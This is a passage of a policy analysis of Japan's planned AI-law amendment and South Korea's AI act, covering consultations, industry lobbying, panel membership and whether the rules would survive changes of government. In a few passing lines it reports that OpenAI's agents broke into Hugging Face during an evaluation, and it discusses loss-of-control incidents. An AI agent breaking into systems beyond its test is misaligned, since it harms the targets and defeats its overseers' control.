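The speed left little time for public comment. In June the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in its comment on the draft plan (2026) that the consultation had lasted less than a week. It accepted that the law did not require a consultation, but asked for about a month and noted that it had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guideline. When the study group consulted on its interim report in the winter of 2024–25, it allowed about four weeks and received 4,557 comments, according to *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*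 (2025). A short consultation matters less for a plan that binds no company, but it would be a poor precedent for technical rules backed by penalties.

### What companies could refuse

The government used Article 16 to test whether a law works without penalties. In October 2026 it set up a seven-member working group to review the act. Three of the members had helped to write the 2024 proposal. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others. One suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

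The group's draft of 18 November stated more bluntly that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The draft does not identify the inquiries or the companies, or give the number of companies. They may not have been frontier developers, because the December plan had earmarked Article 16 studies for deepfakes and similar harms. The draft is therefore not evidence that OpenAI or Google, for example, had refused to answer questions about dangerous capabilities. But nothing in the act would have stopped them from refusing, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

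Members found a second weakness in the wording of Article 16. Its provision on analysing cases is worded for situations in which somebody's rights have already been infringed, and one member asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely. The interim report had recommended investigating serious problems that had occurred or were likely to occur. The act is narrower, and for frontier AI this difference matters most, because a model that can help someone build a pathogen infringes nobody's rights until someone uses it.

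Sector laws did not fill the gap because, as members also noted, they apply close to the point of use. No Japanese law therefore covered a model while its developer was still building or testing it. The 2024 proposal had described much the same gap two and a half years earlier.

### Four weeks in the autumn

The government moved fast once it had decided to act. The earlier study group took 146 days from its first meeting to produce a draft report. The 2026 working group first met on 28 October, and the government had an outline of the amendment 30 days later.

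At the first meeting, members argued about how far a new law should go. Several warned against using it for every risk that involves AI, and said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether it covered them. Others raised stronger measures, including emergency orders and penalties for unsafe conduct itself. They also asked what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when the developer is unknown.

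On 11 November the group's secretariat proposed a way to keep the law narrow, according to 日本時事新聞. It separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from other systems, and certain specified risks from other risks. Binding law would be needed only where a high-performance system involved a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases. The proposal also contained the core of the amendment: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

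The draft of 18 November, which members considered by circulating papers, defined the specified risks as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. The draft adopted the cautious members' position on penalties. It ruled out direct penalties for anything a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI, and proposed "indirect" ones for ignoring the government's demands. Judging by 日本時事新聞's account, it did not mention an emergency order. The group also kept the act's basic policy of promoting AI, and called it inappropriate to regulate development or use as such.

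### What the outline would require

On 27 November the government presented the outline of the amendment. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the amendment would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Argentine news site Infobae gives the fullest account, drawing on Japanese and foreign press reports.

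| Matter | What the outline proposes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, including foreign companies | The measure of performance and the number of users |
| Safety duties | Block outputs that would help cyber or CBRNE attacks | Technical detail, left to guidelines |
| Incident reports | Tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it | The deadline |
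| Enforcement | A recommendation, then an order if the company ignores it without good reason | Whether officials may inspect premises |
| Penalties | For disobeying an order or a demand for a report | The amount |
| AISI | A larger role, perhaps including technical investigations | How large |

The power to demand reports may prove the most useful of the proposed powers. Companies would have to answer questions that are voluntary under Article 16, and the government could demand reports before any harm had occurred if there was a concrete risk. A government that knows little about frontier models needs this power first, because it cannot write a sensible order without information.

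The outline mentions California's usual reporting deadline of 15 days and the 72 hours that laws in New York and Illinois will require from 2027. Korea's draft notice would allow seven days. A 15-day deadline would be too slow for a cyber incident, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

The safety duties, as the press describes them, deal mainly with misuse. Blocking dangerous answers makes it harder for a terrorist to get help from a chatbot, but does little to stop an AI agent from attacking a company's servers during a test. Yet a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法* presents loss of control as the threat the revision is meant to counter. Incidents in which a system behaves in unintended ways would have to be reported, according to *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* by Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. The government would therefore learn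 about a loss of control afterwards, while any duty to prevent one remains vague. Infobae also relays a Seoul Economic Daily report that companies would have to verify the identity or attributes of people who use models with strong hacking abilities.

Even the reporting duty may not cover accidents during testing. The November draft applies to those who provide AI services, and the secretariat had left open how the law should treat research and development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. If the Diet defines providers by the products they sell in Japan, a similar accident with an unreleased model could fall outside the law, unless the reporting duty covers everything a listed company does.

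Foreign companies are a harder problem. The working group thought it obvious that they should be covered if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent, reasoning that a company can fairly be expected to know its duties in a country where it has many users. This makes sense as a basis for jurisdiction, but the number of users in Japan is a poor measure of the danger. An attacker abroad can use a model to attack a Japanese hospital or power grid even if nobody in Japan has an account with the model's provider. The outline excludes services that have no expected users in Japan and no link to the country. The government may have little choice, because it could hardly enforce an order against such a provider.

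Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably have lighter duties. The November draft places the main responsibility on the model's provider, which is sensible because companies using the model can rarely change how it was trained.

As in Korea, a provider would be fined for neglecting its safety duties only if it also disobeyed an order. Japan would issue a recommendation before the order, which gives the provider more time to argue. This is fair when the rules are new, but it is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model already on the market.

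Several reports mention a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about US$627,000). The figure comes from the newspaper Nikkei and is not in the outline, which says only that other Japanese digital laws should serve as a guide. A fine of that size would be about thirty times the Korean maximum but still small for a large developer. A comparison prepared for the working group lists maximum fines of US$1 million in California and, under the EU AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

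The government wants to put the technical detail in guidelines that it can update as models change, and the power to give orders would give those guidelines force. If a company departed from a guideline, the government could recommend that it comply and then order it to. The company could avoid the order by showing a good reason, for example that its own safeguards worked as well. The government could also make the guidelines stricter without returning to the Diet.

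This arrangement should also improve on the consultations of 2026. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on the standards that officials apply when they issue orders, so a guideline used in this way probably could not be rushed through in a week.

### A first stage, or a failure?

The tradition of basic laws, in which parliament adds binding rules later, supports the more favorable reading. By that standard, the AI Promotion Act has served its purpose. The expert panel it provides for was available to host the working group, the act's review clause gave the group a mandate, and the Article 16 inquiries showed the limits of voluntary cooperation. The study group had also said in 2025 that the government should consider new rules if risks emerged that existing rules could not handle, and the government was doing so fourteen months after the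 act took full effect.

The bill will probably also be better than one the Diet would have passed in 2025. Both the interim report and members of the working group expressed doubt that training compute would remain a reliable measure of capability, for the same reasons that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. A law written in early 2025 might well have copied the European or American compute threshold. The new bill can add tests of what a model can do, although the outline still lists compute as a possible measure.

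But most of what persuaded the government in 2026 had been foreseen. The study group had listed cyber and weapons risks, found no law on loss of control, and warned that foreign providers might not cooperate. The 2024 proposal for binding duties came even before the government set up the study group. Then, in 2026, powerful models made the dangers vivid. If a framework allows binding powers only after such a shock, those powers will not be in place for the first one.

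The act took 249 days to go from draft interim report to full entry into force. If the amendment takes as long from the outline of 27 November, the new duties will apply from early August 2027, about sixteen months after the release of Mythos Preview. If algorithms keep improving at the central estimate of their past rate, the compute needed for a given capability will halve twice in that time. August is optimistic, since officials must also write the guidelines and companies will ask for time to prepare.

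The 2025 act's lack of safety duties is easier to defend than its lack of a duty to answer the government's questions. Nobody knew in early 2025 exactly which safeguards to require, and a bad rule could have done the damage that the study group feared. A duty to answer questions, with a modest penalty for refusal, would have cost Japanese startups almost nothing. The government could have questioned developers in April 2026 and known much more by November, although the duty would not have stopped any dangerous model.

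The act helped Japan learn what law it needs, but it failed to tighten the rules because it contained no binding ones. That failure is weak evidence against framework statutes that delegate power to regulate companies. Korea's statute delegates that power, and the Japanese amendment would create a version of it.

As of early December 2026, the government had not submitted a bill. It planned to hold a public consultation and, according to VOV, talks with the ruling coalition parties before the 2027 ordinary Diet session. Much will depend on whether the bill sets the coverage threshold itself or leaves it to a cabinet order, which a later cabinet could tighten or loosen without the Diet's approval.

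## How much did industry shape the Korean and Japanese rules?

Companies in both countries asked for lighter rules and got some of what they wanted. That alone doesn't prove influence, because a ministry may have planned the same thing anyway, or a company may have pointed out a real mistake. A change between a draft and the final text is better evidence if it matches a company's request and officials were not already considering it. But comparing texts can't reveal anything that companies and officials settled before the first draft was published.

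### The Korean decree and its enforcement

South Korea's science ministry released a draft of its decree in September 2025, opened a formal version for comment on 12 November, and kept that version largely unchanged in the decree that took effect in January 2026. The rule for frontier models barely changed from the September draft, which already had both the compute threshold and the additional risk criteria. If frontier developers lobbied for a rule that covers no existing model, they succeeded before September, so comparing the published drafts cannot reveal their influence.

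In the autumn of 2025, while the decree was still a draft, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a detailed list of requests in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*. The paper praised the act's strategy and industrial policy but attacked most of its regulation. ITIF's funders include large technology companies, so its list is a fair guide to what American developers might want, though ITIF does not speak for any of them.

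| What ITIF asked for | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A grace period before fines, with warnings or guidance instead | The ministry suspended fines for at least a year |
| Limits on the data that officials can demand from companies | The ministry suspended investigations except in serious cases, but kept the power |
| No compute threshold for safety duties | The threshold stayed, though the ministry's study group put a replacement on its list |
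| No compulsory labels on AI output | The labels stayed, though some bills would narrow them |
| No power over regulation for the presidential strategy committee | The committee approved a framework for all future AI legislation |

The government met the request about fines most fully, without changing the text. It went further than ITIF had asked when the ministry said that during the grace period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life, human rights violations or serious national harm. ITIF had accepted that officials would demand documents about risk management, as long as they left unrelated business data alone. It also wanted strong enforcement after the transition, with higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches.

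Korea's ministry gave more than a critic requested, so it may not have needed much persuading. It is responsible for promoting the AI industry as well as regulating it, and it told reporters in January that it would put promotion first. The aim it shares with industry explains the pause at least as well as industry pressure does.

The pause also had a practical justification, since companies had no time to study the safety guidelines before the act took effect. Fining a start-up in February 2026 would have been unfair, whoever had lobbied for the delay. But that does not explain why the ministry also gave up routine investigations of the largest developers, which have lawyers, training logs and experience with similar rules elsewhere.

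The dispute over compute shows that comparing what groups requested with what they got can be a misleading way to measure their influence. ITIF wanted parliament to drop the compute threshold and have Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings. Kim Sung-won's bill would also make compute less important, but it would do so by letting the state designate dangerous models of any size. If parliament drops the threshold, ITIF will have got one of the changes it wanted, but the new law could cover far more models than the old one.

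Groups that wanted stronger protection had less success. South Korea's National Human Rights Commission criticised the decree for failing to define high-impact AI clearly, and warned that the people most exposed to harm might fall outside the rules. Civic groups objected that the act's protections for "users" often benefit the hospital or bank that buys an AI system, rather than the patient or borrower who suffers if it goes wrong. The act does give affected people some protections, including explanations of decisions by high-impact systems, but the ministry then read the high-impact category so narrowly that it counted no domestic service in it. The civic groups did get seats in the ministry's March study group, whose opening list of topics included publishing impact assessments of public-sector systems.

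American trade pressure may have influenced the Korean rules, but its effect is harder to trace. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Korea and the United States agreed that American companies should not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers from Korea's digital laws. The text specifically mentions network usage fees and platform regulation, but not the AI act. ITIF had complained about the requirement that foreign companies above certain revenue or user levels appoint a Korean representative, but that requirement survived. Any effect of the trade talks on frontier AI would more likely appear in how the ministry applies its criteria. Officials have said that extending the pause would depend partly on international standards, which gives them considerable room to consider a foreign government's views.

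So industry pressure, if it mattered, probably affected enforcement more than the text, and its effect on enforcement would also be harder to prove. A ministry that rewrites a decree has to publish a draft and invite comments, so anyone can compare the versions. To pause enforcement, it only had to announce the decision at a briefing. A company that wants the pause extended in January 2027 can make its case in a private meeting.

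### Who sat on Japan's panels

The working group that reviewed Japan's AI Promotion Act in the autumn of 2026 has seven members, according to 日本時事新聞. Its chair is Shishido George, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The other academics are Ikegai Naoto of Hitotsubashi University and Okazaki Naoaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo. Okada Atsushi and Tonomura Keiji are lawyers. Okada Yosuke is chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and Naganuma Miho represents Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation.

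Two of the seven members come from business, and Naganuma also works for the electronics company NEC. The two lawyers belong to large commercial firms, whose clients will have to follow whatever rules emerge. But both lawyers and Ikegai had helped write the 2024 proposal for binding rules on frontier developers, so three of the seven members the government chose had already argued for what it now wanted to do.

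Business representatives made up a larger share of the earlier study group, whose work led to a law without penalties. *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (内閣府, 2024), the Cabinet Office's record of the group's September 2024 meeting, lists twelve members as present. Five came from companies or business associations: Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, the Software Association of Japan, the Japan Deep Learning Association and Keidanren. The group also heard from Google, Microsoft, Facebook Japan, NTT and Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group at that meeting.

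Events between the two reviews, above all the arrival of models that could help to carry out serious cyberattacks, seem to explain the shift towards a tougher law better than the reduction in company seats does. Four of the seven people who recommended penalties in 2026 had taken part in the earlier process, which left penalties out. Ikegai, Tonomura and Naganuma belonged to both groups, and Okada Atsushi attended the 2024 meeting as a member of the AI Strategy Council.

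The working group sits under a larger expert panel, where business is much better represented. Sixteen members attended the panel's meeting on 4 November 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Seven worked for companies, including Sony, NEC, the data-centre operator Sakura Internet and the AI developer Sakana AI. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Japanese companies are represented on both bodies, but the developers most likely to face the new duties are foreign and have no seat on either.

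Japanese firms and foreign developers don't have the same interests. A Japanese company that builds products on an American model may be happy for the American developer to carry the legal duties. Keidanren's members therefore probably gain from the November draft, which places the main responsibility on the model's provider, though placing it there is also good policy.

内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) lists Kakinuma Yuka of a national association of consumer advisers as a member of the study group, but the 2026 working group has no consumer representative. Outsiders also cannot tell what the business members argued for, because the minutes of the first meeting leave out the speakers' names. The warning that vague rules would make companies hold back could have come from ABEJA's chief executive or from a law professor.

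### What six companies told the working group

On 11 November the group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SoftBank's language-model developer, SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). The Cabinet Office had asked the companies how they saw the risks, what they were doing about them, and which binding or voluntary rules they thought necessary.

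It later published four companies' papers but withheld those of OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI. 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text of NTT's paper, so its account covers the other three. Those three papers can be compared with the government's plans of November 2026.

| Request | Company | Government's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Anthropic Japan | Included, and already in the secretariat's draft of 11 November |
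| A risk report every six months | Anthropic Japan | Not among the reported duties |
| One evaluation and one report that every country accepts | Anthropic Japan | Only a general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| No duties before a service is released | Google | Unsettled |
| Incident reports mainly for serious harm that has occurred in Japan | Google | Rejected: a concrete risk of harm is enough |
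| Protection for trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Included |
| Equal treatment of foreign providers | SB Intuitions | Included, but members had asked for this on 28 October |

The core of the amendment does not seem to have come from the companies. The secretariat presented the four main elements on the day of the hearing, and all four remained a week later. The newer version distinguished reports of serious incidents from reports the government demands, and gave Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a larger role.

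Anthropic asked for more regulation than the government proposed, at least in one respect. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and wanted the law to require regular risk reports. It may have had commercial reasons, since rules that apply only to frontier developers bind its main rivals, and a duty to write reports adds little work for a company that already writes them. But the request shows that industry did not have a single position, and no government could have done everything that both Anthropic and Google asked.

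Google lost the argument that matters most for safety. It wanted reports limited to harm that had already happened, which would have repeated the weakness that members had found in Article 16. The outline lets the government ask for information earlier.

Google asked to avoid duties before release. On 11 November the secretariat had yet to decide how to treat research, development and the supply of services, though it proposed to deal with service providers first. The draft of 18 November places duties on companies that supply AI services, which may leave models in testing outside the law. This is consistent with Google's request but also with the secretariat's own earlier proposal, so the timing does not show whether Google influenced the draft. The text of the bill will be better evidence, especially if it expressly exempts testing.

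The companies may have had more effect on the conditions around the core duties. The draft of 18 November includes commitments to protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reporting and consider the burden on global companies. 日本時事新聞 notes that these points closely match the submissions, and its account of the secretariat's draft a week earlier does not mention them. Most of these commitments would do little harm to safety. Duplicate reports waste officials' time as well as companies', and a developer that trusts the government with its secrets may tell it more.

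On-site inspections are a more serious case of possible industry influence. The newspaper Nikkei had reported that officials might be able to inspect companies with weak safeguards. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), when the government presented its outline on 27 November, it planned only to consider whether it needed that power. If it did, it would limit the power and protect trade secrets. This could be a late concession to industry, or Nikkei may have described an option that officials had never settled on. Nobody outside the government can tell which without the intermediate drafts. The bill could still include a strong inspection power.

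### When haste shuts companies out

In June, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft Basic Plan. This counts against the idea that industry wrote Japan's AI policy, because a government following a business lobby's wishes would presumably have given companies more time to respond.

The Japan Association of New Economy sent 25 comments, many of them about procurement, tax breaks and training. On regulation, it asked the government to rely mainly on self-regulation based on guidelines and to reduce the liability of companies that follow them, arguing that companies would otherwise have little incentive to obey voluntary rules. It opposed any demand for excessive detail about a system's architecture or training, and asked to be consulted broadly if the government revised the AI act. By November the government had kept voluntary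 rules for most AI and promised to protect trade secrets, but had not announced any reduction in liability. It had also chosen binding duties for the most capable systems, contrary to what the association wanted.

A short deadline hurts small companies, consumer groups and independent researchers more, because they usually need a public consultation to make their case. A company with an executive on the expert panel or an invitation to a hearing can make its case without one. In October 2026 businesses could also report regulatory obstacles to a separate council on AI and digital reform, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. 日本時事新聞 reports that the council collected these reports until 30 October, two days after the working group first met. The council's draft agenda also covered the review of the AI act, so companies could complain about rules in one forum while the government prepared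 new ones in another.

The consultation on the study group's interim report, in the winter of 2024–25, was far more open. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 organisations sent 340. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but so did newspaper publishers, musicians' rights bodies and the consumer advisers' association. Individuals sent 93 percent of the comments, but that share is a poor measure of influence, since one comment that proposes workable legal text may have more effect than a thousand that express alarm.

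Japan plans another consultation before the amendment goes to the Diet. By then the government will have settled the main structure, and outsiders will mostly comment on details. But some of those matter a great deal, such as the performance threshold and whether the law covers models in testing.

### Who else knows how the models work?

Governments can reply that they have to consult companies, which know most about frontier models. Developers have the training logs, see how a model behaves before they add safeguards, and usually hear first when someone misuses it. A minister who wrote a technical threshold without talking to them would probably get it wrong. Some of the advice in both countries was useful, such as the Korean start-up network's objection that operators can hardly measure cumulative compute.

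This is a good reason to hold hearings. It is a weaker reason to give companies seats, because members help decide what the group recommends as well as informing it, and it does not justify withholding a whole submission. OpenAI's paper may well have contained security details that attackers could use, and the Cabinet Office was right to protect those. But one of the questions was which rules the company thought necessary, and an answer to that need not contain any secrets. The public should be able to read OpenAI's answer, because the company is one of those the amendment appears to target and its agents had broken into Hugging Face four months before the hearing.

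Companies also choose what to disclose at a hearing. The power to demand reports would help, but officials also need enough expertise to check the answers. Anthropic, for example, has asked for a single evaluation that every country accepts. This would save developers money and could free Japanese testers for other work. But before Japan relies on a foreign evaluation, AISI staff should be able to repeat it, which requires access to the model.

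## Do the rules survive a change of government?

Companies have to persuade the current officials, but an election can replace them. A parliament that wants strict rules for frontier AI therefore has to plan for ministers who may have campaigned against those rules.

### Why winners write detail

In 1989 the American political scientist Terry Moe built a theory of bureaucracy on the worry that a coalition in power can design an agency however it likes, but its opponents may run that agency after the next election. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) summarises the theory as saying that the coalition protects itself by writing detailed law, hiring professionals who resist political interference, limiting oversight and giving the courts a larger role. Moe thought these protections made agencies worse at their jobs, because rules that constrain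 opponents also constrain the agency. This strategy works in the United States because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a bill, so a law is hard to repeal once passed.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in the same year that later coalitions, as well as officials, may drift away from what the enacting coalition wanted, and that protection against one danger tends to increase the other. An agency that the next government can't control is also hard for its founders to correct. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, adds that detailed limits waste the expertise that made delegation attractive. The less legislators know about a policy's effects compared with officials, the more they gain by leaving officials some discretion.

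Legislators have a strong reason to delegate the rules on frontier AI, because they know little about what next year's models will do. They also have a strong reason to write detailed rules into the statute, because they can't predict who will be minister. Fixing a threshold in the statute would stop a hostile minister from raising it, but it would also stop a worried one from lowering it after an accident.

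*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) examines statutory deadlines as a partial solution. Legislators leave the content of the rules to an agency but require it to write them soon, while their own side still controls the government.

Detail and insulation seem to help policies last, though less than Moe's theory implies. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Close to 60 percent had ended, and turnover in Congress and the White House sharply raised the rate, but agencies protected from presidential control lasted longer. Lewis also identified a weakness in the theory, since a new majority can rewrite the statute. He argues that insulated agencies survive mainly because their policies stay close to what the typical member of Congress wants.

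A statute protects a policy even less in a parliamentary system such as Japan's, where one majority controls both the cabinet and the legislature and can change a law quite easily. South Korea elects its president and National Assembly separately, so a statute there can protect a policy when different parties control the two.

Parties may also leave each other's laws alone because they expect to take turns in office. De Figueiredo models this as a repeated game and reaches a result that runs against Moe: more uncertainty about elections can make restraint easier. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a party wins each election with probability p. While out of office, it gains b per term if the government leaves its programmes alone. While in office, it gains g per term by tearing up its rival's. A party that looks far enough ahead prefers mutual restraint if

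(1 − p) × b > p × g

A party with an even chance of winning an election benefits from restraint if b is larger than g, but one that expects to win nine elections in ten benefits only if b is more than nine times g.

This fits the two countries fairly well. The Korean presidency has passed between the two main camps five times since 1998, so each has reason to expect retaliation. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which de Figueiredo uses as his example of low uncertainty, governed without a break from 1955 until the early 1990s. A party that expects to stay in power has little reason to write detailed rules to bind its successors, and the AI Promotion Act contains hardly any. But Japan's tradition of thin basic laws would explain the lack of detail just as well.

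### An American order that ended in a day

The United States tried to regulate frontier developers without a new statute. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and red-team test results.

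On paper, the executive order was more flexible than the Korean act, because its thresholds were provisional and the commerce secretary could replace them without asking Congress. The department tested the reporting in a survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule to make it quarterly. The comment period closed on 11 October, but the department had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. As his party's platform had promised, he revoked the order that day, 448 days after it was issued.

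Commerce spent more than ten of the order's fifteen months on a proposal and did not finish the rule in time, so it lost the race that MacDonald and McGrath describe. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because a new administration normally has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw one. But it might not have lasted long, because Congress can annul a recent rule by simple majority, and the president's party controlled both chambers in January 2025.

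Some of the work outlived the order. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, under a new name and with a different emphasis, and the figure of 10^26 reappeared in California's SB 53 and the Korean decree. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a policy database, lists the order among the foundational AI legislation that preceded Korea's. But the federal duty to report was gone, and Congress had never voted on creating or ending it.

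### Korea's successor had already voted for the law

The Korean act seems at first to have survived much greater political upheaval. Legislators introduced the first version in July 2020, and by late 2024 the parties had merged 19 bills into one, according to the OECD. The Assembly's science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November. A week later President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. It still passed the AI bill on 26 December. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election in June.

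Yet the parties had settled the text before the crisis began, and the Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly that passed it. Lee's government was carrying out a law its own party had helped write six months earlier. Moe's theory is about a successor who wants to undo the previous coalition's work, and no such government has taken office since Korea passed its AI law.

Lee appointed people with industry experience to the most important posts. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had led AI research at LG (The News International, *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*). Ha Jung-woo, who had run an AI centre at the internet company Naver, became the first presidential secretary for AI, then left to run for parliament and lost. In August 2026 he returned as standing vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy committee (Nam, 2026, *New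 AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Their careers probably influence how they weigh safety against growth, although both also know far more about AI models than most ministers do.

The new government made homegrown models central to its policy. At his first press conference in the new post, Ha said that Korea must be able to build frontier models itself, because other countries might cut off access to theirs. He cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. He also promised to remove obstacles facing industry, such as slow approvals for data centres. Lee's ministers chose the grace period on enforcement, which they could introduce without a vote.

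The statute did limit the new government in some ways. It took office 232 days before the act was due to start and had to produce a decree by then. It could not drop the safety duty or the requirement that large foreign providers appoint a local representative. That requirement covered OpenAI and Google when the act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The science minister also has to present an AI policy plan every three years. A president serves five years, so every administration that completes its term will have to present at least one.

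These limits were weaker than they look, because Lee's party could have used its majority to postpone the act. The start date stayed in place partly because the government wanted to keep it. The statutory deadline also fell after the election, so Lee's ministers, not Yoon's, wrote the decree.

### Japan changed its prime minister and then its mind

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 under Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru, whose coalition had no majority in the lower house. Most major opposition parties supported the bill in both houses, according to CoinGeek's *Japan's new AI laws promote R&D, safeguarding the public*. Takaichi Sanae replaced Ishiba that October, 50 days after the act took full effect. The Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power but changed coalition partners, and Onoda Kimi took over the AI portfolio from Kiuchi Minoru.

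Takaichi used the institutions the act had created, and her cabinet filled the Basic Plan with its own priorities. CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks* reports that, under the July 2026 version, Japan is to seek early access to new models through foreign governments and developers while reducing its dependence on models from particular countries or companies. The act would have suited a prime minister with the opposite priorities equally well, since it sets out in some detail who makes policy but places very few requirements on the policy itself.

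The larger change came from within the governing party. In its 2024 AI white paper, the party wanted as little binding law as possible. *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화* (Asia Today, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a party subcommittee was preparing to ask for penalties against companies that ignored the government's requests for reports. The demand arose mainly from complaints about deepfakes and foreign services that imitated Japanese anime characters, rather than from concern about frontier risk. The same proposal asked for public support for Japanese self-driving software, robot parts and chips.

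Theories about successors do little to explain a party that reverses its own policy while in office. Here the party moved towards stricter rules, and the act's lack of detail made this easier because the party had no earlier set of duties to defend.

Takaichi's government was loosening other rules at the same time. In January 2026 it was planning to let businesses acquire sensitive personal information, such as medical and criminal records, without consent for statistical and other limited purposes (The Japan News, *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations*, 2026). The plan also included penalties equal to the profits from misuse. In June, after the bill passed the lower house, Digital Minister Matsumoto Hisashi defended the change by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" (The Standard, *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*).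 Some opposition parties objected because of the risk of data breaches.

A second effort began in late November, just as the government was presenting its outline of binding duties for advanced AI providers. The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council started work on easing rules that hinder the use of AI and self-driving vehicles, and it aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). The Diet may well still be debating the penalties when the recommendations arrive.

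The two drives are compatible for now. Looser rules on data and vehicles help Japanese companies that build or use AI, while the planned duties fall on a few providers of very capable models, most of them foreign, so a politician can support both and offend few Japanese voters. This becomes harder if Japan's support for domestic AI succeeds, because the government would then have to order a company it had subsidised to hold back or change its best model.

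### Law or agreement?

A new government that dislikes a rule can repeal it, or leave it in the statute book but make it meaningless. The rule's legal form affects the first option much more than the second.

| Rule | To repeal it | To make it meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty of 2023 | The president's signature | Stop asking for reports |
| Korean safety duty | A vote in the National Assembly | A narrow notice or a longer pause on enforcement |
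| Japan's planned duties | A vote in the Diet | Weak guidelines, or no orders |

The Korean and Japanese rules may have survived because they were statutes, or because they had broad support when they passed. The American order was not a statute and also lacked the other party's support, so these three cases don't show which difference explains why it did not last.

Another American order offers some evidence that a rule can survive a change of party without a new statute. In December 2020, weeks before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on how federal agencies should use AI. President Biden could have revoked it with a signature, but he kept it and built on it in his own 2023 order, presumably because his administration also found it useful. Lewis's explanation of why agencies last is consistent with this.

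Agreement between parties therefore probably accounts for most of the stability in Korea and Japan. The statutes contributed less. They set dates and created institutions, and repealing them would have required an open vote. Agreement was also easy to reach because Korea's frontier rule covered no existing model and Japan's act had no penalties, so opponents had little to attack. Rules that cost large developers a lot of money may not keep the same support.

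The record is also very short. As of early December 2026, Korea had not changed government since its act came into force, and Japan had changed prime ministers only within one party. Korea's next presidential election is due in 2030. If the opposition wins, a new minister could narrow the frontier rule by notice, even if the Assembly objected.

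## Does delegated power usually loosen or tighten technology rules?

A minister who can narrow a rule by notice can also widen it, and the Korean and Japanese AI laws are too new to show which is more likely. Governments have held similar powers over drugs, air pollution and industrial chemicals for decades. Nobody seems to have counted how often governments use them to tighten or loosen rules, but political scientists have studied whose views prevail when American agencies write rules, and a few long records show how officials used their powers.

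### Why officials might loosen rules

In the classic account, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and the political process supplies, and asked how relatively small groups manage to obtain it. Part of his answer came from Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A compact group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered public, as the online publication ProMarket (2021) explains.

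Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each and would be worth $4 to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $200 million and the industry would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer could sensibly spend several million dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone would take an afternoon to defend it for the sake of $4.

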